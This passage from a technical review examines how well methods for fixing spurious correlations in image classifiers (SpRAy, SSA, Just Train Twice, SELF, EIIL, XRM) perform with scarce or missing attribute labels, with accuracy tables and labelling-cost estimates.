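Delzer and Bender write that they left out the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, but their tables contain results for that version and none for the asymmetric one. The tables are more reliable because they hold the measurements. The group sizes for Follicles also differ between text and table, so the Follicles percentages are less certain.

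SpRAy put 30 non-smiling faces into the group with the 20% score, and 6 of them were among the group's 10 real members. That is poor but better than chance, since a random set of 30 non-smiling faces would usually contain no more than one or two of those 10. In the evenly split class of asymmetric Camelyon17, where guessing would be right half the time, the labels were only 71.3% and 64.5% correct.

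Even these results took a lot of human work. Clustering programs almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand, after trying many settings and different layers of the network. They also knew which attribute they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce their results.

When SpRAy failed to separate images by the intended attribute, it sometimes grouped them by another. In Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture. The bar came from one hospital and, in this small sample, appeared only on healthy tissue. In CelebA Blond, it grouped faces by background colour. The networks may have used these features, in which case the clusters describe the models correctly, but the face clusters were still useless as gender labels. A developer who wants labels for a particular attribute can't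 direct SpRAy towards it.

### What the label errors cost

Delzer and Bender ran four correction methods on the same trained networks, once with true attribute labels and once with labels from SpRAy. Two were Group DRO and deep feature reweighting. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use the labels to estimate the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the attribute. P-ClArC removes this direction from the features, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it.

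| Dataset | No correction | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% → 5.0% | 50.3% → 49.0% | 37.3% → 39.7% | 53.6% → 75.2% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% → 45.2% | 58.8% → 56.0% | 63.0% → 32.2% | 81.0% → 73.8% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% → 18.8% | 4.8% → 40.8% | 27.6% → 34.6% | 32.6% → 12.6% |
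| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% → 57.5% | 75.6% → 38.6% | 65.3% → 32.2% | 54.9% → 34.7% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 59.3% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 45.8% |

*Worst-group accuracy with true labels → with SpRAy labels.*

Averaged over the table, worst-group accuracy was 22.3% without correction, 51.3% with true labels and 44.2% with SpRAy labels. Mean accuracy over all four groups, which Delzer and Bender used to choose between models, was 63.7%, 74.3% and 71.5% respectively. On both measures, SpRAy's labels gave about three quarters of the improvement that true labels gave, but only on the five datasets where SpRAy's labels were usable. On asymmetric Camelyon17, three of the four methods gave lower worst-group accuracy than no correction.

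Individual results are too noisy to show the effect of label quality. On asymmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, yet P-ClArC's worst-group accuracy was 31 points lower with them than with the true labels. On CelebA Smiling, Group DRO did far better with bad labels than with true ones. The noise probably comes from the small validation set. With two images in a minority group, classifying one of them differently changes that group's validation accuracy by 50 points and the mean over four groups by 12.5 points.

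A fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no attribute labels and averaged 64.1% on the same five datasets. It edits each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If only the watermark has changed, for example, the method adds the edited face to the training set with its original class. It made four edits per image, so the teacher had to judge about 4,000 edited images for 1,000 originals. In these experiments the teacher was another network, trained on balanced data that a real developer wouldn't have. In practice a human expert would have to make those judgements, which could easily take more work than labelling the attribute in the original 1,000 images.

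### Alternatives to SpRAy

SpRAy gave complete labels for only five of Delzer and Bender's nine datasets. It failed on gender in both versions of CelebA Blond, whereas Kim and colleagues got good gender labels for CelebA from CLIP, a vision-language model. Nam and colleagues had also predicted gender well from a small set of human labels. Delzer and Bender write that, apart from labelling by hand, they know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for finding groups. This is too generous to SpRAy and overlooks vision-language models.

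Once someone has named the attribute, even simpler tools may be enough to label it. A short program can measure the background brightness in Squares or the average colour of a tissue image. In Follicles, a mask already hides the surrounding tissue, so counting the visible pixels would probably estimate size fairly well. Of the five attributes, only gender clearly needs a trained model.

Finding an unknown attribute is harder, and the vision-language methods would also have struggled to do it with these data. Bias-to-Text looks for words that recur in the captions of misclassified validation images, but the network made only 16 validation errors in symmetric CelebA Blond, of which at most two could be blond men, and only two in symmetric Camelyon17. Learning beyond Classes would have been affected by the weakness in its score, because the networks fitted every training image in seven of the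 nine datasets.

Language also limits what these methods can find. Zheng and colleagues note that vision-language models typically don't capture size and orientation, so the team handled those with standard changes to the training images, such as cropping and flipping. Follicle size is one such attribute, though SpRAy produced partly correct labels for it. A pattern may also have no everyday name. One network could identify a chest X-ray's hospital from most regions of the image, but a caption would probably just describe a chest X-ray.

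Sometimes the methods find a keyword that doesn't name the attribute. When Kim and colleagues tested photographs with artificial frost, the keyword was "window", since the pictures looked as if someone had taken them through a frozen pane. A developer who took the keyword literally would label windows. The keyword is still useful as a clue, because anyone who looked at the images would see the frost.

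SpRAy doesn't need a name for the attribute, because it clusters whatever the network responds to. It can also use heatmaps from deeper layers, where attributes that overlap in the image may be easier to separate. But in step 5 a person still has to recognise what the examples share. If people can't see the hospital traces in the X-rays, SpRAy could at best separate the X-rays into two clusters that look the same. Hospital records would then be more useful than either method.

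### How often a model's suggestions are right

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, provide a rare count of how many suggestions survive human checking. They wanted a benchmark of spurious correlations that affect general vision-language models, and started from real errors instead of attributes chosen in advance:

1. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images. It got 11,225 wrong.
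2. They asked GPT-4o which errors came from spurious correlations and which features were to blame. This left 1,717 errors.
3. Two members of the team reviewed these, corrected the suggested features where necessary, and kept 194.
4. For each, GPT-4o wrote one scene description with the misleading feature and one without it, and an image generator made ten pictures of each scene. People checked the pictures and rewrote descriptions that hadn't worked.
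5. The researchers tested three models on the pictures and kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

One example is an umbrella that leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy when the picture shows sunshine.

The reviewers rejected 89% of GPT-4o's suggestions. The instructions may have contributed to this, since GPT-4o was told that the error was most likely due to a spurious correlation and was asked for the top two features. A more neutral question might produce fewer false suggestions. Still, with a rejection rate this high, it is risky to use a model's explanation of an error without checking it.

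A feature with no effect could fairly easily pass the final test by chance. If a model were right half the time with or without the feature, a gap of at least three pictures in ten in the expected direction would occur about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show such a gap about 35% of the time. Some of the 124 cases may therefore be false alarms, although each had already passed the human review.

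The 3,880 generated pictures cost eight cents each, or $310.40 in total, not including the calls to GPT-4o or the reviewers' time. The reviewers looked at about 14 suggestions for every case in the finished benchmark.

Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. On the 124 original questions, accuracy ranged from 15.3% to 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o was bound to do badly on these, because it had already got them wrong. On the generated pictures that contained the misleading feature, accuracy ranged from 23.4% to 51.5%, compared with 64.0% to 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%.

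Further training helped more. After the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on generated pictures for some of the correlations, its score rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on original questions about correlations it hadn't seen, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. Newer models may be less easily misled than models from 2025.

These weaknesses matter for labelling because they cause errors on the examples that most need correct labels. Suppose a model labels the backgrounds in Waterbirds but sometimes relies on the bird instead, so that it mislabels 30% of the pictures with an unusual background and 1% of the others. It would label 97.5% of the training set correctly but mislabel about 17 of the 56 waterbirds on land, the group that the labels are supposed to protect.

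### The price of 100,000 labels

Providers charge for commercial models by the token, a small unit of text, and count images as tokens too. The cost of labelling *n* images is

$$C = n\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where *t* is the number of tokens per image and *p* the price per token, for input and output. Prices vary widely between models, so the ones used below are assumptions. If an image and a question take 1,100 tokens, the answer takes 10, and a million tokens cost $1 for input and $5 for output, then 100,000 labels cost $115. At five times those prices they cost $575. If the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning per image, that adds $250 at the lower prices and $1,250 at the higher ones.

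Human labels for the same images would cost $5,000 at the earlier assumption of five cents each. The gap widens with several attributes, because the model processes each image only once. Asking for ten attributes instead of one would add about 90 output tokens per image, or $45 in total at the lower prices. Running CLIP on the developer's own computers takes only computing time. It also keeps the pictures in-house, which matters for sensitive attributes because the EU's rules on using such data to correct bias don't allow other parties access to the data.

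The human check may cost as much as the labels. Suppose one class has 50,000 of the 100,000 images, 1,000 of them in the minority group, and the model mislabels a random 2%. It would assign 1,960 images to the minority group, 980 of them wrongly. Having a person check them all would cost $98 and remove nearly all the wrongly assigned images, bringing the total cost to about $213.

This check doesn't recover group members that the model missed. If the model's errors are random, it misses only 20. If the class influences its predictions and it misses 30% of the group, 300 members are left among about 48,300 images labelled as ordinary. Checking all of those images would cost about $2,400, nearly half the price of human labels for the whole dataset.

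## How far can a small set of attribute labels be stretched?

A developer who knows the attribute can have people label a small sample and use a model to predict the remaining labels. At five cents per label, 993 human gender labels for CelebA would cost about $50, compared with about $9,100 for labelling all of its training and validation sets. But 993 random photographs would include only about nine blond men, and the predicted labels have to be good enough for that group.

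### Spreading labels to the training set

The method of Nam and colleagues, Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), trains one network to predict the attribute and another to predict the class:

1. Split the labelled examples into two halves, one for training the attribute predictor and one for choosing its settings.
2. Split the training set, which has only class labels, into three parts. Train a predictor on the labelled half and two of the parts, then have it label the third. Do this three times, so that every part gets its labels from a predictor that didn't train on it.
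3. While the predictor trains, treat its own confident guesses about unlabelled examples as if they were true labels.
4. After training, give every example its more likely attribute value, even if the predictor is unsure.
5. Run Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, on these pseudo-labels. Use all the human labels to choose the final model.

In step 3, the loss for an unlabelled example is

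$$\ell(x, y) = \begin{cases} -\ln p(\hat{a} \mid x) & \text{if } p(\hat{a} \mid x) \ge \tau_{(y,\hat{a})} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *â* is the attribute value that the predictor thinks more likely, *p*(*â* | *x*) is its confidence and τ is the threshold for the group to which it assigns the example. If the predictor is 97% sure that a photograph shows a man and the threshold is 95%, training pushes its confidence closer to 100%. This lets it learn from many more photographs, but it also reinforces confident mistakes.

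The three-way split in step 2 limits that damage. With 993 labels, it raised the share of blond men the predictor recognised from 71.7% to 75.7%. It requires training three predictors, which took about six hours in total on one graphics card, on top of the 12 hours for Group DRO.

*BARACK* (2022) uses the same two stages, predicting the missing labels and then running Group DRO. When 1% to 33% of the examples have group labels, it reports better results than methods that use none.

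### A confidence threshold for each group

If every group has the same threshold, the predictor learns mostly from the largest groups. SSA therefore fixes the threshold at 95% only for the group with the fewest labelled examples, *g*<sub>min</sub>. For every other group, it picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$n_L(g) + n_U(g, \tau_g) \le n_L(g_{\min}) + n_U(g_{\min}, 0.95)$$

where *n*<sub>L</sub> counts labelled training examples and *n*<sub>U</sub> counts unlabelled ones that the predictor assigns to the group with enough confidence. No group can then contribute more examples than the smallest one.

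The counts for CelebA with 993 labels show the effect:

| | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Share of blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels in the training half | 213 | 206 | 71 | 4 | 0.81% |
| Unlabelled photographs, by true group | 47,750 | 44,617 | 15,240 | 906 | 0.83% |
| Examples used, same threshold for all | 45,897 | 43,201 | 15,344 | 712 | 0.68% |
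| Examples used, threshold for each group | 501 | 528 | 681 | 716 | 29.5% |

The share of blond men rises from 0.68% to 29.5% because their number barely changes while the predictor stops learning from about 98% of the other photographs. The counts in the last two rows are based on the predictor's guesses, so some of the people counted as blond men may be women.

The thresholds also make the predictor misclassify more women. They raised the share of blond men whose gender it predicted correctly from 67.8% to 75.7%, but lowered that share from 98.4% to 92.7% for blond women and from 92.2% to 83.3% for non-blond women. If these rates hold across the training set, the thresholds add about 110 men to the group recorded as blond men, but also about 1,300 women, which lowers the share of men in that group from 72% to 39%.

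Nam and colleagues compare how well the two versions recognise each group, not how accurate the final classifier is, so it is unclear whether finding more blond men makes up for the extra errors.

### Results with smaller budgets

Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples that an early model gets wrong and uses attribute labels only for model selection. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) tested a third use of the same labels, using half to refit the last layer of a network and half for model selection.

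| Dataset | Attribute labels (share of validation set) | Just Train Twice | SSA | Retraining on independent splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 (100%) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Waterbirds | 240 (20%) | 84.0% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Waterbirds | 120 (10%) | 86.9% | 88.9% | 88.2% |
| Waterbirds | 60 (5%) | 76.0% | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | 19,867 (100%) | 81.1% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| CelebA | 3,973 (20%) | 81.1% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
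| CelebA | 1,987 (10%) | 81.1% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| CelebA | 993 (5%) | 82.2% | 86.7% | 87.3% |

*All accuracies are worst-group accuracies. The numbers of labels are rounded.*

With the smallest budget, SSA beats Just Train Twice by 11.1 points on Waterbirds and 4.5 on CelebA. Training on the labels is evidently better than using them only for model selection. On the sixteen-group version of CivilComments, however, SSA scored only 0.2 points higher, reaching 69.5% with 5% of the validation labels, while Just Train Twice reached 69.3% with all of them.

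With 993 labels on CelebA, SSA came within 1.8 points of the 88.5% worst-group accuracy that Group DRO reached with all 182,637 labels in the training and validation sets. If blond men are the worst group in both cases, the gap is about three of the 180 blond men in the test set. Each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points for SSA and 1.2 for Group DRO. That is too few runs to establish a difference of 1.8 points or to rule out a larger one. For the same reason, SSA's 89.8% with labels for the full validation set doesn't show that predicted labels are better than true ones.

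SSA and retraining on independent splits are also too close to rank. At 5%, they differ by less than a point on both datasets, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues tuned their method for the smaller budgets but used default settings for the full validation set, which may explain why the method did better on CelebA with 20% of the labels than with all of them.

### Eight blond men

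The 993 labelled photographs included eight blond men. Four were used to train the attribute predictor and four to choose its settings, so a single photograph could change the predictor's measured accuracy on blond men by 25 percentage points. A random half of such a sample would contain at most one blond man about 6% of the time. If all three runs used the same photographs, their standard deviation doesn't include the luck of which photographs were drawn.

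SSA can work with so few because it predicts gender rather than the group, so it also learns what men look like from the 206 labelled men who aren't blond. Even without unlabelled photographs, a predictor trained on the labelled half recognised 68.7% of blond men as men. This depends on the attribute looking similar in both classes. A chest drain probably looks much the same whether or not the patient has a collapsed lung, but a scanner's effect on an image might vary with the disease.

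The result also relied on information beyond the 993 labels. Nam and colleagues took the learning rate and penalty for Group DRO from earlier work on CelebA, and those settings may have required more labels to find. A developer with a new dataset would have to find them using a group as small as the eight blond men.

The even split of the Waterbirds validation set makes small labelling budgets look even better. A random sample of 60 validation images includes about seven waterbirds on land, while a sample of 60 training images would include none about half the time.

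Nguyen and colleagues also refitted the last layer on part of the training set, which lacks this advantage. With 10% of the training set, about 480 pictures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 83.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. With 120 validation pictures, only half of which were available for refitting, it was 88.2%. Each refitting set contained about six waterbirds on land, but getting them from the skewed training set took eight times as many labels. The training-set experiment also used the full validation set for model selection, so it used about 1,680 labels in total. With 5% of the training set, the researchers couldn't obtain any waterbirds on land and had to leave the result out.

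### Retraining on independent splits

Retraining on independent splits is simpler than SSA because it doesn't predict any attribute labels:

1. Train a network in the standard way on the examples without attribute labels, and keep the version with the best average accuracy.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and refit that layer with Group DRO on half of the labelled examples.
3. Use the other half to choose the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

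This is close to deep feature reweighting, which also refits the last layer on held-out examples but balances the groups instead of running Group DRO. In tests that used 30% of the training set for refitting, Group DRO did better than two ways of balancing the groups. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 90.4%, compared with 86.1% for cutting the groups to equal size and 85.0% for reweighting them. On MultiNLI, it beat the better of the two by 11 points.

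Refitting only the last layer also helps when labels are scarce, because a full network can memorise a small group. When Nguyen and colleagues applied Group DRO to the whole network with the same labelled examples, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 79.8% on Waterbirds and from 90.4% to 78.3% on CelebA, but did not change on CivilComments.

As with deep feature reweighting, the labelled examples should be ones the network has not trained on. Refitting the last layer on examples from the first stage gave a worst-group accuracy of only 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA.

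Unlike SSA, this method can learn about blond men only from the blond men in the labelled sample, so their number matters more. An experiment by LaBonte and colleagues suggests how much. They refitted the last layer on 368 CelebA photographs with the two hair colours balanced, and replaced some of the blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with 92 blond men, 83.7% with 46 and 78.2% with 23. On CivilComments, cutting the worst group to a fortieth of its original size lowered worst-group accuracy by less than a point. More labels for a rare group therefore help much more on some datasets than on others.

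### Choosing which examples to label

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest searching within one class for rare examples. In CelebA, labelling 993 blond people would cover about 59 blond men instead of nine. SSA would still need some labels for people who aren't blond, but splitting the 993 labels evenly between the two groups would cover about 30 blond men.

Active learning goes further by using the model to choose which examples to label. LaBonte and colleagues developed a version called selective last-layer finetuning, or SELF. It compares a fully trained network with an earlier version of the same network, finds the held-out examples on which their predictions differ most, and obtains the class label of each. It then adjusts the last layer using those examples. They tested it with 20, 100 and 500 examples.

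| Examples used to adjust the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Largest disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

*Worst-group accuracy. CivilComments has four groups here.*

Choosing by disagreement helped on three datasets, but scores from random selection varied by as much as 6.4 points (one standard deviation), so only part of the gain is likely to be real. More importantly for the budget, the method saves class labels, not attribute labels. SELF still used attribute labels for model selection, on about 9,900 photographs in CelebA. Accuracy held up well with 1% of those, or 99 photographs. A random 99 photographs would contain no blond men about 40% of the time, so this result suggests that SELF's settings matter little, not that 99 labels can identify the best ones.

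Another of their selection rules may be more useful for attribute labels. When they chose the held-out examples with the highest loss, 25% of the selected CelebA photographs showed blond men, compared with 1% of all held-out photographs. This rule needs class labels, which the developer already has in this case. An annotator could label gender for the selected photographs first. The researchers didn't test this use, and the selected men would be the ones the network classifies worst. Delzer and Bender point out that correction methods need labels for at least a representative subset, so some of the budget should still go on random examples.

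The theoretical work has a similar limitation. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, study how to find a classifier with a low worst-group error from as few labels as possible. Ordinary active learning compares classifiers only on examples where they disagree, which can pick the wrong one when there are several groups. In their example, two classifiers disagree on half of each group:

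| | Error where they disagree | Error where they agree | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier, group 1 | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| First classifier, group 2 | 33% | 50% | 42% |
| Second classifier, group 1 | 34% | 0% | 17% |
| Second classifier, group 2 | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The first classifier has a slightly lower worst-group error on the examples where the two disagree (33% compared with 34%), but the second has a much lower one over all examples (25% compared with 42%). Rittler and Chaudhuri therefore also request some labels where the remaining classifiers agree, which takes few labels because one estimate per group applies to all the remaining classifiers. However, the algorithm saves no attribute labels. Every label in their analysis is a class label, and the algorithm can request examples from any group, so someone must already have sorted the data by attribute.

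### Ten examples per group

A recent study reduces the number of labels further by using a large pretrained model. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, had an expert pick ten images from each group, or 40 for two classes and two attribute values. They converted the images into vectors with CLIP, or with a medical version of it, and averaged the 20 vectors for each attribute value. Every other image gets the value whose average is closest:

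$$\mu_a = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} z_i^{(a)}, \qquad \hat{a}(z) = \arg\max_a\ \cos(z, \mu_a)$$

Here *z* is an image's vector, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This step requires no training. On Waterbirds, picking more than ten images per group brought little improvement. The method then trains a small network on top of the frozen model to give images of the same class similar features even if the attribute differs. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.1%, the same as SSA's with 60 labels, although the underlying networks differ and this method also used the bird's species.

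The figure of 40 leaves out the search for rare images. An expert drawing pictures at random from each class of the Waterbirds training set would check about 400 to find ten waterbirds on land and ten landbirds on water.

The predicted labels may also be worse than they seem. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the task was to detect pneumothorax, and the spurious attribute was the presence of a medical device. Nadir and colleagues report an area under the curve of 97.3% for the predicted device labels. But device and diagnosis are so closely correlated in these data that predicting the device from the diagnosis alone would score 97.4%.

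The group sizes are more informative. In the training and validation sets, 690 X-rays showed a pneumothorax without a device, but the method put only 307 X-rays in that group, so it must have mislabelled at least 383 (56%). Even so, weighting the examples by predicted group raised a simple classifier's worst-group accuracy from 35.6% to 71.0%, and the full method reached 73.0%.

With so few labels, each mistake also matters more. The researchers deliberately changed 20% of the expert's labels on photographs of skin lesions, where the attribute was a ruler in the picture. Worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 58.9%, about the same as with simple weighting using labels predicted from the correct set. Having a second person check 40 images would be an easy precaution.

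### One chosen attribute at a time

All these methods use or extend labels for an attribute that someone has already chosen. If people label gender in 993 photographs, SSA can predict gender for the other 162,770 in the training set, but it can't detect that glasses also matter. Even true gender labels didn't prevent the large fall in Jo and colleagues' test with glasses, and predicted labels contain no more information than true ones.

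A second attribute needs its own labels. The 993 photographs would probably include few, if any, blond men with glasses, so the developer would have to search for that combination separately.

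## Can a model be debiased with no attribute labels in its training data?

Several methods train without any attribute labels, using the behaviour of a biased model trained first. If that model classifies birds mainly by background, it will misclassify many waterbirds on land, and its features for them will resemble those for landbirds. An example that is misclassified, or whose features resemble those of another class, probably belongs to a minority group.

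Lin and colleagues proved that the inputs and classes alone aren't enough to confirm that the suspected attribute is the spurious one. Each method therefore replaces the labels with an assumption, usually that a network learns the spurious attribute sooner or more strongly than the real feature. Many also use attribute labels on validation data to choose their settings.

### Learning from a biased model's errors

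Learning from Failure, which Nam, Cha and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains two networks side by side and makes the first one biased on purpose. If *p* is the probability that this network gives to the correct class, its loss is

$$\ell = \frac{1 - p^{q}}{q}$$

where *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, −ln *p*, this multiplies each example's effect on the network by *p*<sup>q</sup>. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tested the method and settled on *q* = 0.5 for Waterbirds and CelebA. An example with *p* = 81% then keeps 90% of its usual effect, while one with *p* = 4% keeps only 20%. The biased network therefore learns mostly from examples that it already finds easy.

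The second network gives each example the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where ℓ<sub>B</sub> and ℓ<sub>D</sub> are the usual losses of the biased and the second network. If a waterbird on land has losses of 3.0 and 1.0, its weight is 0.75. If a waterbird on water has losses of 0.1 and 0.9, its weight is 0.1. The assumption is that the easy examples are the ones where the spurious attribute matches the class.

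Just Train Twice is simpler, because it has no special loss and runs the two networks one after the other:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early, and collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set *E*.
2. Train a new network in which each example in *E* counts λ times and every other example counts once.

The second network minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

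Suppose a training set has 200 pictures, one of which shows a landbird on land but is labelled "waterbird". The first network classifies pictures by background alone, and λ is 19.

| Training pictures | Number | First network's answer matches the label | Count in the second training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 95 | yes | 95 |
| Waterbirds on land | 5 | no | 95 |
| Landbirds on land, right label | 94 | yes | 94 |
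| Landbird on land, labelled "waterbird" | 1 | no | 19 |
| Landbirds on water | 5 | no | 95 |

The background is now almost useless as a clue, since 50% of the pictures with water and 55% of those with land are labelled "waterbird". But the mislabelled picture's share of the training data has also risen, from 0.5% to 4.8%. The first network classified this bird correctly, and the second is trained on 19 copies of the picture with the wrong label.

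On the real Waterbirds training set, Liu and colleagues stopped the first network after 60 passes through the data and used λ = 100. They report how strongly each group was over-represented in the error set, which gives these approximate counts:

| Group | Training pictures | In the error set | Share of training before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
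| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |

The error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but more than half of it is waterbirds on water. The first network probably misclassifies many of these because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Without their extra weight, about four fifths of the waterbirds in the second training would be on land, so the background would become a misleading clue in the opposite direction.

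The choice of individual pictures in the error set hardly affects accuracy, which was still 86.0% when Liu and colleagues replaced each picture with a random one from the same group. Keeping the set fixed does matter. When they recomputed it from the second network's errors every 10 or 20 passes, accuracy fell to 77.1% and 72.1% respectively, probably because the second network stops relying on the background and its errors then no longer indicate which pictures belong to the minority groups.

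Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy over standard training by 34 points on CelebA, 5 on MultiNLI and 12 on the sixteen-group version of CivilComments. Learning from Failure raised it by 30, 2 and 1 points. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.6% with standard training to 88.0% with Just Train Twice and 85.1% with Learning from Failure. Both methods still used attribute labels for model selection.

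### Clusters and inferred environments

A second group of methods uses a network's features instead of its errors. Seo, Lee and Han (2022) cluster the features of each class and treat the clusters as pseudo-attributes, which stand in for the values of an unlabelled attribute. They then give more weight in training to small clusters with high losses. The method assumes that examples with the same attribute value have similar features. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) quotes worst-group accuracies for this method of 82.5% on CelebA but 71.4% on Waterbirds, slightly below the 72.6% it quotes for standard training.

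A newer clustering method, from the CVPR 2025 conference, comes with an explicit condition for success. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Let Samples Speak*, compare each example with the average features of every class, and assign it to the minority group if it lies closer to another class's average than to its own. They analyse a simplified case in which the bird contributes +1 or −1 to the features and the background contributes +*B* or −*B*. If the two match in a fraction ρ of each class, the rule finds the minority group when

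$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$$

When ρ = 95% and *B* = 2, the average waterbird has a background feature of 1.8 and a bird feature of 1, and the average landbird has −1.8 and −1. A waterbird on land has features of −2 and 1, which puts it 3.8 units from the waterbird average but only 2.0 from the landbird average, so the rule finds it. With *B* = 1, the distances are 1.9 and 2.0, so the rule leaves the same bird with the other waterbirds.

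Once the groups are known, the method averages the two groups of each class with equal weight, which cancels the background feature in the example. It then learns to rescale each feature so that examples move towards this average, leaving out any class in which the rule found no minority group. Finally, it adjusts the classifier to the rescaled features. None of these steps needs attribute labels, and together they take a few minutes because the network itself doesn't change.

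Li and colleagues report an average gain of 20 percentage points in worst-group accuracy over standard training, across four image and text tasks and a medical dataset. This gain is large but not unusual, since LaBonte and colleagues' method SELF also gains about 20 points on average on the four benchmarks.

Environment inference looks for a division of the training data instead of a minority group. EIIL, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel published in 2021, starts with a network trained in the standard way and multiplies its scores by a number *w*. For a division into environments *e*, it computes

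$$\sum_{e} \left(\frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

where *R*<sub>e</sub> is the average loss in environment *e* and *f* stands for the network's scores. The sum is large if raising the network's confidence would help in one environment and hurt in another. EIIL searches for the division that makes the sum largest, then trains a second model to work equally well in every part.

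Suppose the network relies only on the background and gives each picture a score of 2 for the class the background suggests. Raising its confidence lowers the loss on usual pictures and raises it on unusual ones. If EIIL puts usual pictures in one environment and unusual ones in the other, the sum that it maximizes is 3.16. If both environments each contain 5% unusual pictures, the sum is 0.04. The search therefore recovers the right division, but only because the network relies on the spurious attribute. If the network relied on the real feature, the search would separate the examples on which that feature fails, and the second model would learn to avoid the feature. This explains why EIIL succeeded on one version of Lin and colleagues' test and failed on the other.

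XRM (cross-risk minimisation) trains two networks on different halves of the data and uses the mistakes each makes on the half it hasn't seen. This avoids a problem with looking for errors on training examples, which is that a large network eventually fits them all. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes worst-group accuracies of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA for XRM followed by Group DRO, with no attribute labels even for model selection. The scores for EIIL, with attribute labels for model selection, are 78.7% and 83.3%.

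### Refitting the last layer without attribute labels

Deep feature reweighting needs attribute labels to balance the groups. LaBonte and colleagues tested how much of its benefit remains without those labels. Their simplest substitute, class-balanced last-layer retraining, samples equally from each class rather than from each group. It uses half of the validation set and needs only class labels.

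They compared it with SELF and with their own version of deep feature reweighting. All three methods started from networks trained in the standard way, except that the classes were balanced.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (four groups) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training on all the data, no refitting | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer refitted, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
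| Last layer refitted, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

*Worst-group accuracy. The last two methods also use attribute labels for model selection.*

Balancing the classes helps most on CelebA and CivilComments, where the worst group belongs to a rare class. Blond people make up 15% of CelebA's held-out photographs, and balancing raises their share to half. The share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 3.0%, still far below the 25% used in deep feature reweighting. The refitted layer probably predicts "blond" more often for everyone, which corrects some errors on blond men without removing its reliance on gender. On MultiNLI the classes are already equally common, so balancing them changes nothing. Class balancing therefore assumes that the worst group belongs to a rare class.

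SELF, which uses the examples on which an early and a finished network disagree most, does better on CelebA and MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues explain the choice of examples with a simplified model in which a network's score is α*c* + β*s*, where *c* is the real feature and *s* the spurious one. If α + β is the same for both versions, their scores differ by

$$(\beta_1 - \beta_2)(s - c)$$

If the first version puts weights of 0.3 on the bird and 0.7 on the background, and the second puts 0.6 and 0.4, their scores differ only when *c* and *s* differ. For a waterbird on water, *c* and *s* might both be 1, so both versions give a score of 1. On land, *s* is −1 and the difference is at its largest. The first version gives −0.4 and the second gives 0.2, so they put the bird in different classes. The argument works whichever version relies more on the background, whereas Just Train Twice needs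 the early network to be the biased one.

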